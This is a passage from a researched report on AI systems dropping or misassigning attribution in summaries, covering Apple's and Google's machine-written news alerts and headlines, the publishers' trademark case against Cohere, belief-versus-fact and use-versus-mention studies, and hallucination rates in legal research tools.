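Suppose the *Morning Ledger*'s app sends the alert "Guest column: Mortgage cap will push prices up", and the phone shortens it to "Mortgage cap will push prices up" but keeps the paper's logo. An entailment check would pass the shorter version, but without the guest label, a reader could conclude that the paper opposes the cap.

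Most of the real cases that drew complaints were cruder. Software wrote a false summary, and a phone displayed it under the name of an outlet that had reported something else.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for recent Apple devices, can condense several alerts from one app into a single short alert. On 21 November 2024 it apparently merged three New York Times alerts into a notification that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, not that he had been arrested. A journalist at ProPublica drew attention to the notification online. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot, and the New York Times declined to comment.

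Three weeks later, on 13 December, some iPhone users received an alert under the name BBC News that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The alert's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The alert came 48 hours after the feature's UK launch, according to TechSpot's *Journalism group urges Apple disable AI summaries*.

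The BBC's own alert had begun "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court", according to a screenshot in the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. The summary kept the name and the shooting but left out the outburst, the court and the victim. The model may have turned a description of the suspect into a new event because it had to fit the story into a few words.

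*On-Device Foundational Biases*, by the research group AI Forensics, gives some support to the idea that Apple's summariser fills gaps by guessing. The researchers had the model summarise 70,000 passages in which it was unclear which worker a pronoun referred to. In 77% of cases, the model picked a particular profession anyway. In another 900 ambiguous passages, about social groups, it invented an association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of its size. The researchers made the passages ambiguous on purpose to test for social bias, so these rates don't apply to news alerts. But a model that guesses who "she" refers to could also guess who made a statement.

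The BBC complained to Apple in December and received no reply until Monday 6 January 2025. On Friday 3 January, Apple's summaries of BBC alerts contained more errors. Users read that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the match began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The BBC said that Apple's summaries "in some cases completely contradict" its reporting.

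Apple replied that the feature was optional and still in beta testing. It promised an update to make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Until then, the only sign was a small icon showing an arrow and two lines of text, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. Readers who did not know the icon had good reason to think that the BBC had written the alert.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a clearer label would leave users to check whether the news was true. A label would have addressed the false attribution, though not the false news itself. A reader who knows that Apple wrote a sentence has less reason to blame the BBC for it.

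Publishers could not opt their apps out of Apple's notification summaries. TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable?* (2025) pointed this out and called it a problem for Apple "to put words in the mouths of others". Users could turn the summaries off, but those who trusted them had no reason to.

On 16 January, after another error involving the Washington Post, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple also italicised the remaining summaries and added a warning about errors to the settings. An analysis in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* said Apple had harmed news organisations by showing false headlines next to their logos.

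Apple restored news summaries in test versions of its software after suspending them for about six months. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* dates the return to the fourth developer beta, in July 2025. Users now had to choose whether to include news apps, and 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the warning they saw in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Apple also made summarised news alerts look different from other summaries, as 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows.

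Apple then brought back summaries for news apps for everyone in the finished version of iOS 26, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*. The current system, iOS 27, still offers notification summaries and lets users pick which apps to include, according to Apple's user guide. The guide does not mention any special treatment of news.

Nobody outside Apple knows how common the errors were. Apple did not disclose how many problems users had reported, and the known examples are ones that somebody noticed, saved and published. These may under-represent attribution loss, because a false alert about a prime minister's arrest is easy to notice, while one that dropped "minister says" from a forecast about house prices would probably have gone unreported.

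Much of the public record comes from BBC News, which was reporting on the BBC's own complaint. But the main facts don't depend on its reporting, because Apple acknowledged the problem and withdrew the feature.

### Google's headlines in Discover

Google Discover is a personalised feed of articles in Google's app and on the home screens of many Android phones. In late 2025 Google began testing machine-written headlines there. The technology site 9to5Google had published an article advising readers not to buy a certain wireless charger in the hope of faster speeds, and Google gave it the headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels". 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a 'feature' because they 'perform well'* explains that this is false. PC Gamer's *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours* warned readers that the headline they had clicked on might not be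 the magazine's. According to Android Authority, Google had given the headline "BG3 players exploit children" to a PC Gamer article about players of the video game *Baldur's Gate 3* building an army of unkillable children.

In January 2026 Google made its machine-written headlines permanent, saying the feature performed well for "user satisfaction". It said that each headline belongs to an overview of a topic that several sites have covered and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline".

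On that account, the headline doesn't express any single publisher's view, but the layout suggests that it does. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) describes topic cards that show up to three outlets' icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11". The picture comes from the outlet named first, and tapping it opens that outlet's article, while tapping the headline opens Google's summary. A card for a single outlet's article has a "Follow" button, which the topic cards lack.

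A careful user could work out from these details that the first outlet did not write the headline, but someone scrolling through a feed is unlikely to look for a missing button. Google's notice that the text is AI-generated appears only after the user taps "See more". The design therefore has much the same weakness as Apple's original icon.

Some of the errors reversed what an outlet had reported. Google put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite, according to *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). The CJR article adds that the topic cards often link to just one story, which weakens Google's argument that they summarise many.

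Other summaries changed an outlet's stance. 9to5Google had reported that Waze, a navigation app, was telling users about "new" features it had announced nearly two years earlier. The site put "new" in quotation marks to cast doubt on the word, and it complained that the machine-written headline lost this nuance. This error is closer to those in the broadcasters' audit than a false report of an arrest is, because a reader would still learn about the features but not that the site doubted they were new.

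Google also tried machine-written headlines in its main search results. In March 2026 The Verge, another technology site, found that Google had replaced its headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that this was a small experiment and that it had no plans to roll the feature out. A search result normally links to a single page, so Google could not have called this headline an overview of several outlets.

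As with Apple, the evidence consists of examples that the affected sites collected. 9to5Google did think that a headline on another PCMag article was a concise, if messy, summary. The examples show that Google placed false and slanted headlines beside outlets' names, but they don't establish an error rate.

### Whom people blame

In October 2025, alongside the broadcasters' audit, the BBC published research on whom people blame for errors in AI news summaries. The EBU's foreword to the audit reports that 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if a summary contained errors. People held both the AI provider and the news brand responsible.

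In the same research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. Someone who trusts the summary has little reason to open the original article and discover that the publisher wrote something else.

The 42% is what people predicted about themselves, not a measured fall in trust. They may overestimate how harshly they would judge the BBC, especially if they have just been asked to think about errors. Or they may underestimate it, because they read in the question that an AI system made the mistake, while users who saw the Mangione alert had only a small icon to indicate this.

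A separate survey, on the use of AI in media more broadly, had similar findings. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a ten-minute online survey of 2,000 people in the UK, found that 63% looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI. They still held media brands directly responsible. That seems fair when a newsroom chooses to use AI, but less fair to a publisher whose alerts Apple rewrote without its consent.

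### False origin as a trademark claim

Some publishers have sued over this, citing trademark law, which protects names and logos partly so that buyers can tell who made a product. A company that puts a newspaper's name on text the newspaper never wrote may mislead people about where the text came from. The term for this in the Lanham Act, the US federal trademark statute, is "false designation of origin".

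Fourteen publishers, including the Guardian, the Atlantic and Politico, sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in February 2025. They accused it of passing off "inaccurate" and "substandard" articles as theirs, according to Axios' *News publishers sue Cohere for copyright and trademark infringement* (2025).

The alleged mechanism differs from that of Apple's software, which condensed a real BBC alert badly. Cohere's model, Command, can fetch web pages before it answers, but the trademark allegations concern its answers when a user has switched this function off. If the user then asks for a particular article, Command "will often hallucinate an answer, completely manufacturing the text", according to the complaint. This text appears with a name or mark indistinguishable from the publisher's own.

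In the Cohere case, the user names the publisher in the request, and the model writes text to go with the name. The broadcasters' audit raised a similar suspicion about questions that named a broadcaster, but Cohere's model supposedly invented the whole article, not just the link between a view and its holder.

In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused Cohere's request to dismiss the trademark claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) explains that these claims rest on Cohere's display of the publishers' trademarks with hallucinated articles. In *Cited and Indicted* (2025), the law firm Thompson Coburn called the refusal the most novel aspect of the case.

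The ruling does not establish that Command invented articles, or how often it did so; the word "often" comes from the publishers. McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, explains that a judge at this stage must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they add up to a plausible claim.

Cohere disputes that ordinary readers ever see such text. It says that the publishers engineered their scenario with a demonstration tool for developers, and that its customers mainly use its models to analyse internal data in fields such as finance and healthcare. According to the publishers' reply, as reported in MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Court To Deny Cohere's Motion To Dismiss Copyright Case*, the company also argued that the outputs had not reached "a meaningful segment of consumers". This matters because a trademark claim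 of this kind depends on whether people are likely to be confused. A developer who has turned off a model's web access and asked it for a *Guardian* article may well suspect that the text is invented.

The publishers answer that this does not relieve Cohere of liability. Their trade association, the News/Media Alliance, adds in *Publishers Urge Court to Reject Cohere Motion to Dismiss* that Cohere's own marketing promotes access to the latest articles. According to the complaint, Cohere's free online demonstration included a ready-made request to summarise recent technology news. If that is right, Cohere expected at least some people to use it for news, although Command is not alleged to invent articles when it summarises news with web access switched on.

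An older Supreme Court case limits what publishers can do with the word "origin". The company Dastar had sold videos about the Second World War under its own name without crediting Fox, which had produced most of the content, by then out of copyright. *Weaponizing Trademark Law When Copyright Won't Work*, by Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, summarises the 2003 decision as holding that "origin" means the producer of the physical goods, not the creator of their content. Dastar had made the cassettes, so putting its name on them did not misstate their origin.

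This decision could be an obstacle for a publisher that sued because a chatbot had retold its article without naming it. In the claim against Cohere, the publishers make the opposite complaint, that their names appear on text they did not create. On this reading, US trademark law gives a publisher a better chance against a system that wrongly adds its name than against one that leaves it out.

Even a win for the publishers would not obviously help SVT, because Gemini called it a critic of Viktor Orbán in its own text and did not present the answer as an SVT article. A win might not help the *Ledger* either if a chatbot attributed Ana Keller's guest column to it. The *Ledger* did publish the column, and the chatbot's mistake would be to treat Keller's opinion as the paper's.

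Publishers have brought related claims against other AI companies. Dow Jones and the New York Post accused Perplexity of false designation of origin in 2024. The New York Times argued in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft that false or inferior text under its name diluted its trademarks. Dilution means weakening or tarnishing a famous mark. A publisher can claim it without showing that anyone was likely to be confused, so Cohere's argument about its small audience would be less useful as a defence.

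In the Cohere case, both sides have until 18 December 2026 to ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, under the schedule reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (2026). Their joint trial plan is due the same day.

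## Quoted opinions restated as facts

Attribution loss occurs when a model drops the attribution from an opinion and states it as fact, as Copilot did with a politician's praise of NATO. The publishers suing Cohere object to the reverse error, in which their names appear on text they never wrote. The broadcasters' audit did not count attribution loss separately.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools a fixed set of documents, asked the kinds of questions a reporter might ask, and found errors in 12 of 40 answers. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they described documents in ways the text didn't support, or turned one person's opinion into a general statement.

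### Forty answers about the TikTok ban

The documents were 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. The five questions ranged from "What are the most dominant arguments for banning TikTok in the United States?" to a request for a point-by-point account of the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with testimony, data and page numbers.

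The researchers asked each tool every question with 10, 100 and then all 300 documents. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave ten answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM gave fifteen each. Gemini received the full text of the documents with each question, while ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages from them. NotebookLM also cited the passages it used.

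One of the authors checked the answers sentence by sentence, using a taxonomy of errors that Vipula Rawte and colleagues had published in 2023. It classifies each error in three ways:

- orientation, meaning whether the model distorted a correct prompt or elaborated on a false one
- category, such as a wrong number or a wrong date
- degree, from mild (a questionable detail added to correct information) through moderate (a false but plausible claim) to alarming (a fabrication or a fundamental distortion)

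| Tool | Answers with an error | Average errors in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the ChatGPT and Gemini counts shown in its table, but the table's version fits the number of answers each tool gave and the paper's other totals. By the table's counts, there were about 36 errors, of which half were moderate and five were alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which did not appear in the document it cited.

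Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations and advise newsrooms to choose tools that enforce them. They may be right, but with only 40 answers a gap of this size could easily be chance, and they call their own results directional.

### Why the errors ended up under "miscellaneous"

Almost all the errors fell into the taxonomy's "miscellaneous" category, so the errors in that category were reread and sorted by theme. Two patterns stood out.

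In attribution drift, also called attribution loss, a tool restates a quoted opinion as fact. A senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and the worries of someone quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" but didn't say who held the view.

In the other pattern, the tools confidently described the documents themselves, calling an article "written for a general audience" or a court filing "intended for legal practitioners", although nothing in the text supported this.

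A taxonomy of wrong numbers and invented entities doesn't cover the senator's opinion well. TikTok may well be dangerous, in which case the tool's sentence contains nothing false. But readers can't tell that a politician said it, so they can't consider how much he knows or what he wants. The severity scale doesn't fit well either, because it grades what a model has added, and here the model has left out the attribution. The paper suggests new categories for newsroom use, including attribution loss and unsupported descriptions of a source or its audience.

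The annotator found 12 faulty answers, but the paper doesn't count the two patterns separately, so the share of answers in which the annotator saw a dropped name is at most 30%. A second annotator might have reached a different figure. Most of the five questions asked what people had argued, so the tools could reasonably have answered with a list headed "Arguments for a ban". In such a list, an item like "TikTok gives China access to Americans' data" would read as somebody's argument, although it wouldn't say whose. The paper gives no rule for such cases.

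Hagar and colleagues saw attribution drift both in the tools that fetched passages and in Gemini, which had the full documents, so splitting documents into passages can't be the only cause.

### AI browsers and an 83% score

Several web browsers can now summarise the page a user has open. Xia, Batorski and colleagues tested this feature in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet for *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026). In February and March 2026 they collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, ranging from MSNBC to Fox News.

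In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither supported nor contradicted. The share of supported sentences was 88.3% for Edge, 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. The paper concludes that earlier audits, including the broadcasters', were too pessimistic.

The tasks differ enough to account for much of the contrast. A browser summarising one open article doesn't have to search for sources, choose between them or keep the claims of 300 documents apart. The units also differ, since Hagar and colleagues reported the share of answers with at least one error, whereas the browser score is a share of sentences. Only 42.1% of Comet's summaries were fully accurate, compared with 25.3% of Edge's and 12.1% of Chrome's. The browsers look worse than the newsroom tools when scored by summary,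 but the browser study used a broader definition of error, which included correct background information that wasn't in the article.

An annotator examined 880 sentences from 90 summaries to see what kinds of errors the score reflected. In total, 163 sentences contradicted the article or went beyond it. The largest group was attribution errors, with 51 sentences, or about 6% of all those examined.

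Many of these errors arose when a browser merged what two speakers had said. In one article, a single rights advocate forecast about 200 immigration agents and pre-dawn raids in Chicago, while local officials expected only that raids would take place in several cities. The summary attributed the whole forecast to "rights advocates and local officials", which made the advocate's details appear to have official backing.

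Xia and colleagues rank attribution errors as less serious than inaccurate wording. Some are minor, as when a summary uses a plural for a single source. Others involve no opinion, such as naming the wrong author for a book. But the attribution error involving the Chicago forecast would matter to a reader deciding whether to believe the forecast.

### What the score does with a missing name

None of the annotator's categories covers a claim repeated without saying who holds it. Whether the 82.8% figure reflects these omissions depends on how the researchers calculated it.

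They used GPT-5.5 in two steps. It first turned each summary into a list of sentences that make sense on their own, with an instruction to "preserve attribution, hedging, and specifics". So if the summary said "Reeve expects prices to fall", the list kept his name, but if the summary had already dropped his name, there was no attribution to preserve.

In the second step, GPT-5.5 compared each sentence with the article. Its instructions were to ignore references to the article's author, type and outlet, and to label a sentence "supported" if the article supported every remaining fact. They did not cover cases where an article reports a claim without endorsing it. The table shows how these instructions might apply to Ana Keller's guest column about the mortgage cap. The labels are predictions because nobody has run the test.

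| Sentence in the summary | What is wrong | What the model would check | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Morning Ledger* warns that the cap will push prices up. | It credits the newspaper with Keller's view. | The cap will push prices up. | Supported |
| Young families will be able to buy again. | The minister's name is missing. | The same sentence | Unclear |
| Reeve expects rents to rise. | It credits the minister with Keller's view. | The same sentence | Contradicted or unverifiable |

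The score should catch the error about Reeve. It would probably miss the one about the *Ledger*, because the model removes the newspaper's name before checking. It might or might not catch the attribution loss in the middle row. A lenient judge would find the words in the column and call them supported, as an entailment check might, but a stricter one would notice that Keller reports the promise only to reject it.

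The researchers checked GPT-5.5's labels against those of human annotators, and the two matched on 94% of the 880 sentences. This suggests that GPT-5.5 applied the score's definition reliably. It doesn't settle whether the sentence in the middle row should be accepted, because people following the same definition could accept it too.

The team also had a classifier that could rate how well a text identifies its sources, but decided against using it on the summaries. They reasoned that a summary always scores well because it attributes its claims to the article. But attributing a claim to the article is different from attributing it to the minister. A browser summary such as "The article explains that young families will be able to buy again" names a source but omits that the prediction is Reeve's.

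The choice of verb can also present an opinion as fact. One summary in the study, of an MSNBC article about government "dividend checks", begins by saying that the article "explains" that the checks were never realistic. "Explains" presents this judgement as correct, whereas "argues" would have attributed it to the writer. The researchers cite the summary for a different reason, as a case where condensing an article made it sound more fearful. They found that weaker hedging often caused this change.

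Edge sometimes made the opposite error, making an author's position sound more like an open question. Comet reported that one article argued it was misleading to blame Donald Trump. Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether" Trump was responsible, then mentioned its criticism of the other side.

### Can models tell a belief from a fact?

If models confuse what someone believes with what is true, that might explain why a senator's opinion turns into a fact. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues built a test called KaBLE, short for Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation, to find out. They published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. (Suzgun also led the later test of chatbots on BBC stories.)

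*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) describes a test built from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history, medicine and mathematics. Half were true, and the researchers had altered the other half to make them false. From these they made 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Some tasks ask whether a sentence is true. Others quote a speaker who says "I believe that…" and ask whether the speaker believes it, or ask the same about James or Mary. The most complex tasks nest one person's knowledge in another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows".

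The team tested 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives separate averages for older models and for those released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in recognising true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in recognising false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
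| Drop when a first-person belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when a third-person belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The last two rows compare true beliefs with false ones. Newer models accepted that Mary held a false belief in 95% of cases, but accepted that the user held one in only 62.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on users' true beliefs to 64.4% on their false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

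Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the claim is a myth, instead of answering "10%".

The models also had difficulty with the word "know". Nobody can know something false, so "I know that" followed by a falsehood is a contradiction. According to Dolan, the models rarely pointed this out and instead checked the statement or rejected it. This could matter for summaries, where changing "the minister believes" to "the minister knows" endorses the claim while still attributing it to him.

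### Why models correct the speaker

Zou thinks models fail because they lack a consistent picture of the person they are talking to. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) instead think models can do the task but answer the wrong question, checking whether the claim is true when asked whether the user believes it.

They gave the first-person task to ten models whose weights anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and varied the verb. The question took the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" With "believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "vaguely remember" the gap grew to 50 points. With "seriously doubt" it reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. This pattern makes sense if the models were checking whether X was true,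 because a model that does so will be less likely to accept that a user believes a falsehood or doubts a truth.

The models' written reasoning also supports this explanation. In a sample of responses, 43% mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. When the researchers instructed the models not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar verbs. Requiring fact-checking lowered it to 37%.

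If the models had no idea what the user believes, it would be hard to explain why one sentence of instruction improves their scores so much. But the right answer is always "yes", so an instruction that only made the models more agreeable would also raise the score. The researchers suggest mixing in questions such as "Do I not believe X?", which would help rule this out, but they haven't yet done so.

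A separate experiment on the models' internal workings did guard against this problem. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while the model wrote its answer. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in recognising false statements fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not just become more likely to say yes. The other nine models improved less or not at all, so this is evidence about one small model.

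The study did not include the most advanced commercial models. The best recent evidence on them concerns third-person beliefs and is favorable. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where a character wrongly believed an object to be, and 0% to the one that held it. GPT-4o was much less consistent.

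### Answering a question and writing a summary

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Does Jonas Reeve believe that his cap will help young families?" The question supplies the minister's name and the claim, so the chatbot only has to confirm that he believes it. KaBLE's questions work this way.

A user who asks for a summary doesn't say who made each claim. The chatbot has to identify Reeve as the source of the promise to young families, although the sentence containing it has no "he said". It then has to keep his name in the summary, even though that takes up space. A model could get a perfect score on KaBLE and still leave his name out, stating "Young families will be able to buy again" as a fact.

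A chatbot may also do badly on KaBLE, by lecturing its user about the 10% myth, and still write "according to the minister" in every summary. It might even add the attribution because it treats the minister's claim as false.

*OmniToM* (2026) provides some direct evidence that models can answer questions about beliefs correctly without recording those beliefs correctly. The benchmark tests both abilities on the beliefs of each character in a story. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but recorded that a character knew of an event that had happened in the character's absence. The most accurate of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 86% of the labels for these beliefs right. Such a record is closer to what a summariser needs than a yes-or-no answer is, but a summariser must also choose what to leave out.

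KaBLE's claims also differ from most claims in a newspaper. The researchers chose statements that are clearly true or false so that they could grade the answers. The senator's opinion about TikTok is neither, and a model that tries to check it will find that experts disagree about it.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A speaker uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit in "Bananas have a peel", but mentions it in "'Bananas' has seven letters". Quoting somebody is also a kind of mention, because the quoted words are there to show what that person said. Discussions of the distinction go back to Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine in the 1930s and 1940s.

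Mistaking a quoted claim for the writer's own became a practical problem when websites started to filter harmful posts automatically. Someone who writes "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate" repeats a false claim to refute it. A filter that matches only words may delete the refutation.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often language models made this mistake. They paired hateful or false statements with replies that opposed them, many of which repeated some of the original wording. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it.

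GPT-4 had the lowest overall error rate, but it classed 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation as if their writers were using the harmful language themselves. The chat version of GPT-3.5 made this mistake less often but the opposite mistake more often, treating about half of the statements that spread misinformation as if their writers were only quoting it.

The team also asked the models to judge, as a moderator would, whether each text was hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the replies to hate speech and 10% of the replies to misinformation. It was more likely to flag replies that it had misread as use in the first test (16%) than those it had understood (5%).

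GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those without, even though quotation marks show that the words are someone else's. The researchers suspect that people reserve exact quotation for the worst language, which then sets off the filter. Few replies had quotation marks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The models did better when the writer condemned the claim in strong terms such as "fake" or "lies", and were more likely to mistake a writer who disagreed politely for a supporter.

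GPT-4 drew the distinction better when its prompt included a definition, worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. Wrongly flagged replies to hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and those to misinformation from 10.2% to 4.2%. GPT-4 still caught nearly as many harmful posts as before.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced both models several times. The nearest later work, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), tested eight AI systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 300 social media posts containing slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, to express pride or friendship. No system reliably agreed with them. Giving the systems explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their stated reasons more than their decisions.

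This result is compatible with the 2024 one, in which a definition made a large difference, because the tasks differ. A person who reclaims a slur is using the word rather than quoting it, and the sentence may contain nothing that distinguishes it from an insult, so the system has to work out who is speaking and to whom. A refutation usually contains words that mark the quoted view, such as "the claim that". The later study therefore shows a limit to what definitions can do, but it doesn't show whether current models still confuse a quotation with the quoter's own words.

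### How much of the newsroom finding the tests explain

The tests count against the simplest explanation of attribution drift, that models can't understand that an opinion belongs to somebody. Recent models handle third-person beliefs well, and the senator's opinion at the hearing is one. The tools might have answered correctly if Hagar and colleagues had asked whose opinion it was. Since they didn't ask, a tool could have missed the link between the opinion and the senator while reading, or omitted it while writing.

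The habit that Nguyen and Salim describe could be part of the cause. A model that attends to whether a claim is true may treat the person who made it as a detail. But in their experiment the habit led models to dispute claims they judged false, whereas the newsroom tools repeated opinions as if they were true. The habit could explain both results only if models drop the names from claims they rate as plausible and keep them on claims they rate as implausible, which none of these studies tested. If models do this, they will lose attributions most often when the claim also seems plausible to the reader, who will then be unlikely to notice.

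Confusing use with mention would explain a somewhat different error. A model that mistakes a quotation for the writer's own words should credit the claim to the writer. For Keller's column, it would produce "Keller writes that the cap will bring house prices down", which attributes the claim to the wrong person. This would become attribution loss only if the model also left out Keller's name, perhaps because it treated her as a reliable source.

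The tests provide little evidence about the writing itself. A tool that condenses 300 documents into a page has to cut most of what they contain, and names are easy to cut. Users may encourage this by asking for the dominant arguments without asking who made them. An experimenter could test these explanations by varying the length of the summary and the wording of the question while keeping the documents the same. The newsroom study changed both the questions and the number of documents, and it had too few answers to separate their effects.

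The tests also don't account for the tools' remarks about who a document was written for. KaBLE presents a model with a belief and questions about it, and the moderation experiments give it a sentence to classify. Neither gives the model a chance to make up an audience.

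## Litigants' arguments reported as court rulings

Most court judgments contain views that the court rejects. A judgment typically sets out each side's arguments and a lower court's findings before the ruling, and a judge who disagrees may add a separate opinion. Only the ruling, which a majority of the judges supports, states the court's position.

This makes judgments a clearer test of attribution than news articles. It is hard to prove that SVT has never criticised Viktor Orbán, but a judgment normally ends with an order such as "affirmed" or "reversed", which a reader can check a summary against. Lawyers also have a professional duty to report rulings accurately, so courts investigate some errors and publish what they find.

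Suppose a group of builders challenges Jonas Reeve's mortgage cap in court, arguing that the law lets the finance minister regulate banks but not limit what families may borrow. The trial judge agrees and strikes down the cap. On appeal, two of the three judges uphold the cap, and the third agrees with the trial judge. The appeal judgment contains three statements that the cap is unlawful, from the builders, the trial judge and the dissenting judge, and only one that it is lawful, from the majority. A search tool that fetches passages about whether the cap is lawful may well return more passages stating the losing view than the winning one.

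The *holding* is the court's decision on a legal question it had to answer to settle the case. Here, the holding is that the minister may impose the cap. A *dissent* is the opinion of a judge who disagrees with the outcome. American federal appeals courts normally decide cases in panels of three judges, but a court can rehear an important case *en banc*, with all of its judges or, in the largest court, with a group larger than the usual three. The en banc decision then replaces the panel's.

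### Three research tools and 202 questions

American lawyers look up judgments mainly in two commercial databases, Lexis and Westlaw. Their owners added chatbots in late 2023 and promoted them as a solution to invented case law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI in *Hallucination-Free?*. Thomson Reuters owns both Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, which answers only from articles by the company's own lawyers. All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation.

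The researchers put 202 questions to each tool between March and May 2024. They had preregistered the questions, filing the list with an independent body beforehand so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, some of them from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned law that varies between places or had changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion.

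People with legal training scored every answer by hand. An answer was *correct* if it was accurate and relevant, and a single false statement made it incorrect. A correct answer was *grounded* if it cited legal documents that supported its key claims. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support what it said. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

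| Tool | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database to consult. But when Westlaw and Practical Law did answer, their answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Westlaw's high hallucination rate may be partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more chances to include a false statement.

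To check the scoring, a fourth person rescored 48 answers without seeing the first scores. The two sets of scores matched in 85% of cases, and agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 0.77 is about twice the figure for the *NewsBench* specialists. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with it being easier to establish what a court decided than whether the evidence supports a claim in the news.

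### How a defendant's announcement became a court's view

*Bragg v. Linden Research* was a case against the company behind the virtual world *Second Life*. According to Westlaw's tool, "the court recognized" that users had full intellectual property protection for what they created or owned in the game. The court actually wrote that "Linden announced that it would recognize" this protection. The model kept the verb but replaced the defendant with the court. Courts often recognise rights, so the result sounds natural, and a lawyer could easily cite it as authority for a right that this court had not granted.

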